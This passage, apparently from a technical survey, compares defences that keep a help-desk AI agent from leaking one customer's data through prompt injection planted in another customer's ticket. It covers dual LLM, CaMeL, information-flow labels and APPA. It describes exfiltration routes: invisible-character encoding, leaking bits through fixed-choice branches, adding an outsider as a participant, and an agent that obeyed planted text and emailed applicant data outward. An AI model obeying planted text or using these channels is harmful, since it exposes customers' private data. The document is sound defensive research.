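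Changes to these permissions take effect immediately, according to Atlassian's guide for administrators. Allowing a type of access, such as Write, also allows any permissions of that type that Atlassian adds later. An administrator who wants to review each addition first has to switch this off.

A less restrictive option is to let the AI agent draft replies and have a person post them. *Agentao* (2026) describes a ticket triage design with separate DraftReply and SendReply tools, so an organisation can withhold SendReply from the agent. The agent may also send low-risk replies itself if the organisation's policy allows it. That would restore the loop for T1, because a reply about an ordinary login problem looks low-risk. The design is an illustration, and the paper gives no security results for it.

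When the agent writes drafts, T2's address reaches the outsider only if the support engineer posts it, so she faces the same task as with an approval prompt. She may not be able to see the address in the draft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that planted text can make an AI agent encode data in characters that don't appear on the screen. A program should remove such characters before the engineer gets the draft.

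Restricting the AI agent to internal notes also keeps the address from the outsider. The engineer then writes each reply herself, using the note as a guide. This design requires a tool that can write internal notes, which Atlassian's apparently couldn't do as of June 2026. The note also stays in T1, so the address could still leak if another AI agent later reads the whole ticket and posts a public reply. An agent that can reply publicly therefore shouldn't see these notes.

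Hiding the AI agent's login credentials from the model doesn't break the loop, because the agent can still make every call that the credentials permit. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested their company's product for hiding credentials, and all 16 checks had the expected result. But they also write that "a valid token with write authority remains a valid token with write authority". The outsider in T1 needs only a reply that the agent posts with the engineer's credentials, not the credentials themselves.

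### Separate reading from acting

Splitting the work between two models can keep the planted text away from the tools. One model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and returns only values from fixed lists, such as a category and an urgency. A second model uses the tools and acts on those values without receiving the ticket's text.

For T1, the reader might return "login problem" and "normal". The planted text could make it return "urgent" instead, moving T1 up the queue, but neither list includes an instruction to copy another customer's address. The acting model can assign the ticket to a team and send a standard reply about login problems. It can't respond to details, such as the login failing only on a phone, because no field contains them.

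A free-text field called "summary" could carry the planted text to the acting model, which the design is meant to prevent. Old tickets have to go through the reader too, because outsiders wrote most of them and any could contain planted text.

This is a strict version of the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe it as one of six patterns, all based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger consequential actions. The table below applies five of them to T1. In the sixth, the AI agent writes a program, as in CaMeL, discussed below.

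| Pattern | How it handles T1 | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks an action from a fixed list, such as sending a password reset link, and never sees the result | Make it pick the wrong action |
| Plan then execute | The AI agent fixes its tool calls before it reads T1 | Change the text of a planned reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each ticket and returns a fixed value, and another step combines the values | Falsify the value for its own ticket |
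| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads T1 and stores its output, which the acting model can use but not see | Change the stored output |
| Context minimisation | The program removes T1's text after the model has turned it into a database query | Influence the query |

How well plan-then-execute works depends on the engineer's request. If she asks for a summary of T1, the plan contains only `read_ticket`, and planted text can't add a search or a reply. If she asks the AI agent to resolve T1 using similar tickets, the plan contains all three calls from the original attack, so the planted text only has to change what the reply says. The dual LLM pattern has the same weakness if the model without tools receives both T1 and T2 and writes the reply.

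For the furniture chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest an action selector that compares each message with a list of approved requests. This is safe as long as every approved request is safe to carry out, but an honest customer whose request isn't on the list gets no help. They argue for this and their other design patterns with ten case studies rather than attack tests.

### Follow the data with labels

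Information-flow control can catch the address in a planned reply. Each piece of data carries a label that lists who may read it, and a program checks the leak condition before each write.

| Call | Who may read everything the AI agent has seen so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket(T1)` | Outsider, staff | Goes ahead |
| `search_tickets(...)`, which returns T2 | Staff | Goes ahead |
| Public reply on T1 | Staff | Fails: the outsider can read T1 but isn't on the list |
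| Internal note on T1 | Staff | Goes ahead |

For the public reply, d in the leak condition is everything the AI agent has seen, not only the text of the reply. The check runs outside the model, so the wording of the planted text can't affect it.

The check also blocks harmless replies. Once the AI agent has read T2, it can't post even "please reset your password" on T1, because the program can't determine whether the sentence reveals anything about T2. Reading more tickets doesn't help, since another label can only shorten the list. An agent that replies before it searches avoids this problem. Similarly, the sub-agents in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) keep their tools at first and face restrictions only after they read untrusted data.

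Many systems label data as trusted or untrusted. If a service desk barred its AI agent from all writes after reading untrusted text, the agent would become read-only, because every outsider's ticket is untrusted.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines labels with the dual LLM pattern. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. A privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no untrusted data, and writes a short program. A quarantined model without tools processes the untrusted text. Other software runs the program, tracks which data each value depends on and checks a security policy before each tool call.

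If the support engineer asked for an answer to T1 based on similar tickets, the program might:

1. read T1;
2. have the quarantined model choose a category for it;
3. search for old tickets in that category, which returns T2;
4. have the quarantined model write a reply from T1 and T2;
5. post the reply on T1.

The planted text can't add a sixth step, but it can still get T2's address into the reply in step 4, which step 5 then posts. Only a policy about who may read the data would stop step 5.

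Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without such a policy, or any other, on a version of the AgentDojo tasks for teams of AI agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. This is good evidence that CaMeL stops planted text from adding tool calls, but it doesn't show that CaMeL would catch the address in step 4.

Planted text can also spread from one agent to another. In one test, a user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. One AI agent read the applicant database, which contained planted text, and a coordinating agent included the summary in its instructions to a third agent. The third agent treated the planted text as a command and also emailed the data to an outside address, even though every agent used CaMeL. A new version that passes instructions and data separately reduced the attack rate to 0.0%,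 with a modest loss of useful work for the strongest models. A service desk where one agent sorts tickets and another answers them would need the same separation.

Enforcing security policies can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that this version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

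Real support work could be harder still. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on AgentDojo and on more changeable tasks. GPT-4o completed far fewer of the changeable tasks with any of the defences than without one. A service-desk agent often can't plan its steps before reading the ticket, which is a particular problem for designs like CaMeL.

These designs also cost more to run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that CaMeL produced about 35 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on 17 tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. CaMeL cost $5.40 in total, compared with $76.07 for FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built around their information-flow rules. The tests with defences allowed up to five attempts per task, which probably explains part of the increase.

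CaMeL's tracking isn't complete either. Garby and colleagues give an example in which a program changes a public value only if an account balance is low. CaMeL marks the value as secret only if the change happens. If the balance is high, the value stays public, and an email that depends on it reveals that the balance is high. An outsider can't write CaMeL's program through a ticket, so this is an unlikely way to steal T2's address, but it shows why CaMeL's design doesn't prove that data can't leak. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose tracking has a machine-checked proof. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

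### APPA

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) tries to make labels less restrictive by giving the AI agent approved ways to continue after a blocked call. It checks each call twice. Before the call, it calculates what the label would become, which catches a tool that reads and sends private data in one step. After the call, it checks the returned data before the model sees it, in case the tool returned more than its description specified.

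For T1, this could work as follows:

1. The AI agent reads T1, so the label lists the outsider and staff.
2. It tries to search for T2. APPA calculates that only staff would remain on the label, so the search can't go ahead unless the agent accepts that restriction.
3. Instead, the agent starts a temporary branch, a copy of the conversation that reads T2 and may return only one value from a fixed list of solutions, such as "reset the password".
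4. APPA discards the branch, and the agent posts the solution on T1.

The public reply in step 4 is allowed only if the organisation has decided that outsiders may see values from this list. Kravchenko and colleagues warn that passing a format check doesn't make a value public information. The branch starts with a copy of the planted text, which could influence which value it chooses. A list of eight solutions can reveal at most three bits of information per branch, and an eight-digit account number contains about 27, so an outsider would need at least nine branches to get the whole number. A number field that accepts eight digits could leak it in one branch.

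APPA can also let a person or a fixed rule approve one exact reply, without loosening any later check. An approved program can instead remove the private details from the data.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on simulated tasks. It completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks on AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark, and 87% to 91% on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office scenarios. No attack succeeded in 1,320 test runs. One Bench-Corp scenario resembles the T1 problem because the AI agent must answer one client about a support file without sending that client's information to another client.

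These results are promising, but the runs repeated 44 task designs, and the researchers designed Bench-Corp to test APPA's own mechanisms. Two configurations of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp tasks, with attack success rates of 26% to 35%. But Kravchenko and colleagues wrote those FIDES policies themselves, and the policies lacked several rules that the scenarios required, so the comparison is little evidence of how FIDES would perform with a complete policy. Without the suggested ways to continue, APPA's completion rate with one model fell from 88% to 35%, while attacks still failed. APPA therefore improves on ordinary blocking mainly by helping agents complete more tasks.

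Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because newer models resist its attacks even without a defence. GPT-5.6 Luna resisted all of them in 160 undefended runs. With such a model, an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo is almost no evidence that a defence works.

### Keeping the labels correct

For labels to protect T2, the program needs accurate descriptions of the tools and a record of every ticket's requester, participants and organisations, and of whether each comment is public or internal. If an administrator described Atlassian's comment tool as one that writes internal notes, the check would compare T2's label with staff alone and let a public reply through. APPA can look up group members when it runs a check, but its proofs depend on the lookups and tool descriptions being right.

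Even a correct list of readers may not be right for everything in a ticket. If a support engineer mistakenly pastes T2's address into a public reply on T1, the program will treat the address as something the outsider may read.

People who gain access later are harder to deal with. Suppose the AI agent posts the other customer's address on T2, where only she and staff can read it, so the check correctly passes. A week later, she shares T2 with her employer's organisation, and her colleagues can read the old reply. The check runs only when something is written, so it doesn't run again. Kravchenko and colleagues say their model of how APPA recovers from a blocked call doesn't cover changes such as a widened access list.

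A service desk could store the label with each comment the AI agent writes and recheck the label whenever someone adds a reader. If the check fails, the service desk could hide the comment until a support engineer reviews it.

The program also has to check whenever the AI agent tries to add readers to a ticket. Otherwise, planted text in T1 could get the agent to add the outsider to T2 as a participant, which would expose the whole ticket without copying any of it.

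### Keep production data away

A working help desk can't fully follow Supabase's advice to keep AI agents away from production data, because T1 is production data. Supabase also recommends CaMeL, but only to customers who run the whole system, including the model. A support team that connects Claude to Atlassian's server usually can't change how Claude plans its tool calls.

The team could follow part of the advice by letting the AI agent open only T1 in the live system and search a redacted copy of old tickets. The agent could then find out how a colleague solved T2 without seeing the address or account number. Automatic redaction would still miss some private details in free text, such as a key in a pasted log.

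### The designs compared

| Design | Condition it removes | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester-scoped reading | The AI agent can reach data the outsider may not read | No access to other customers' tickets or internal notes | Recommended, not tested on tickets |
| Read-only AI agent | The AI agent can write to the ticket | No automatic replies or updates | Recommended; blocks the write-back by design |
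| Drafts that a person posts | The AI agent can write to the ticket by itself | Staff time, and people can miss a leak | Recommended; experiments on approval show its limits |
| Internal notes only | The outsider can read what the AI agent writes | Staff have to write the replies | Recommended, not tested on tickets |
| Reader model with fixed fields | An AI agent with tools reads the ticket | No answers to details in the ticket | Recommended; argued from the design |
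| CaMeL with a policy on readers | The outsider can read protected data in a reply | Half the completed tasks in one banking test | Measured on simulated tasks, often without policies; not proved |
| APPA | The outsider can read protected data in a reply | Labels for every ticket and descriptions of every tool | Proved under assumptions; measured on simulated tasks |
| Redacted copy of old tickets | The AI agent can reach private data, except what redaction misses | Work to prepare and update the copy | Based on Supabase's advice, not tested on tickets |
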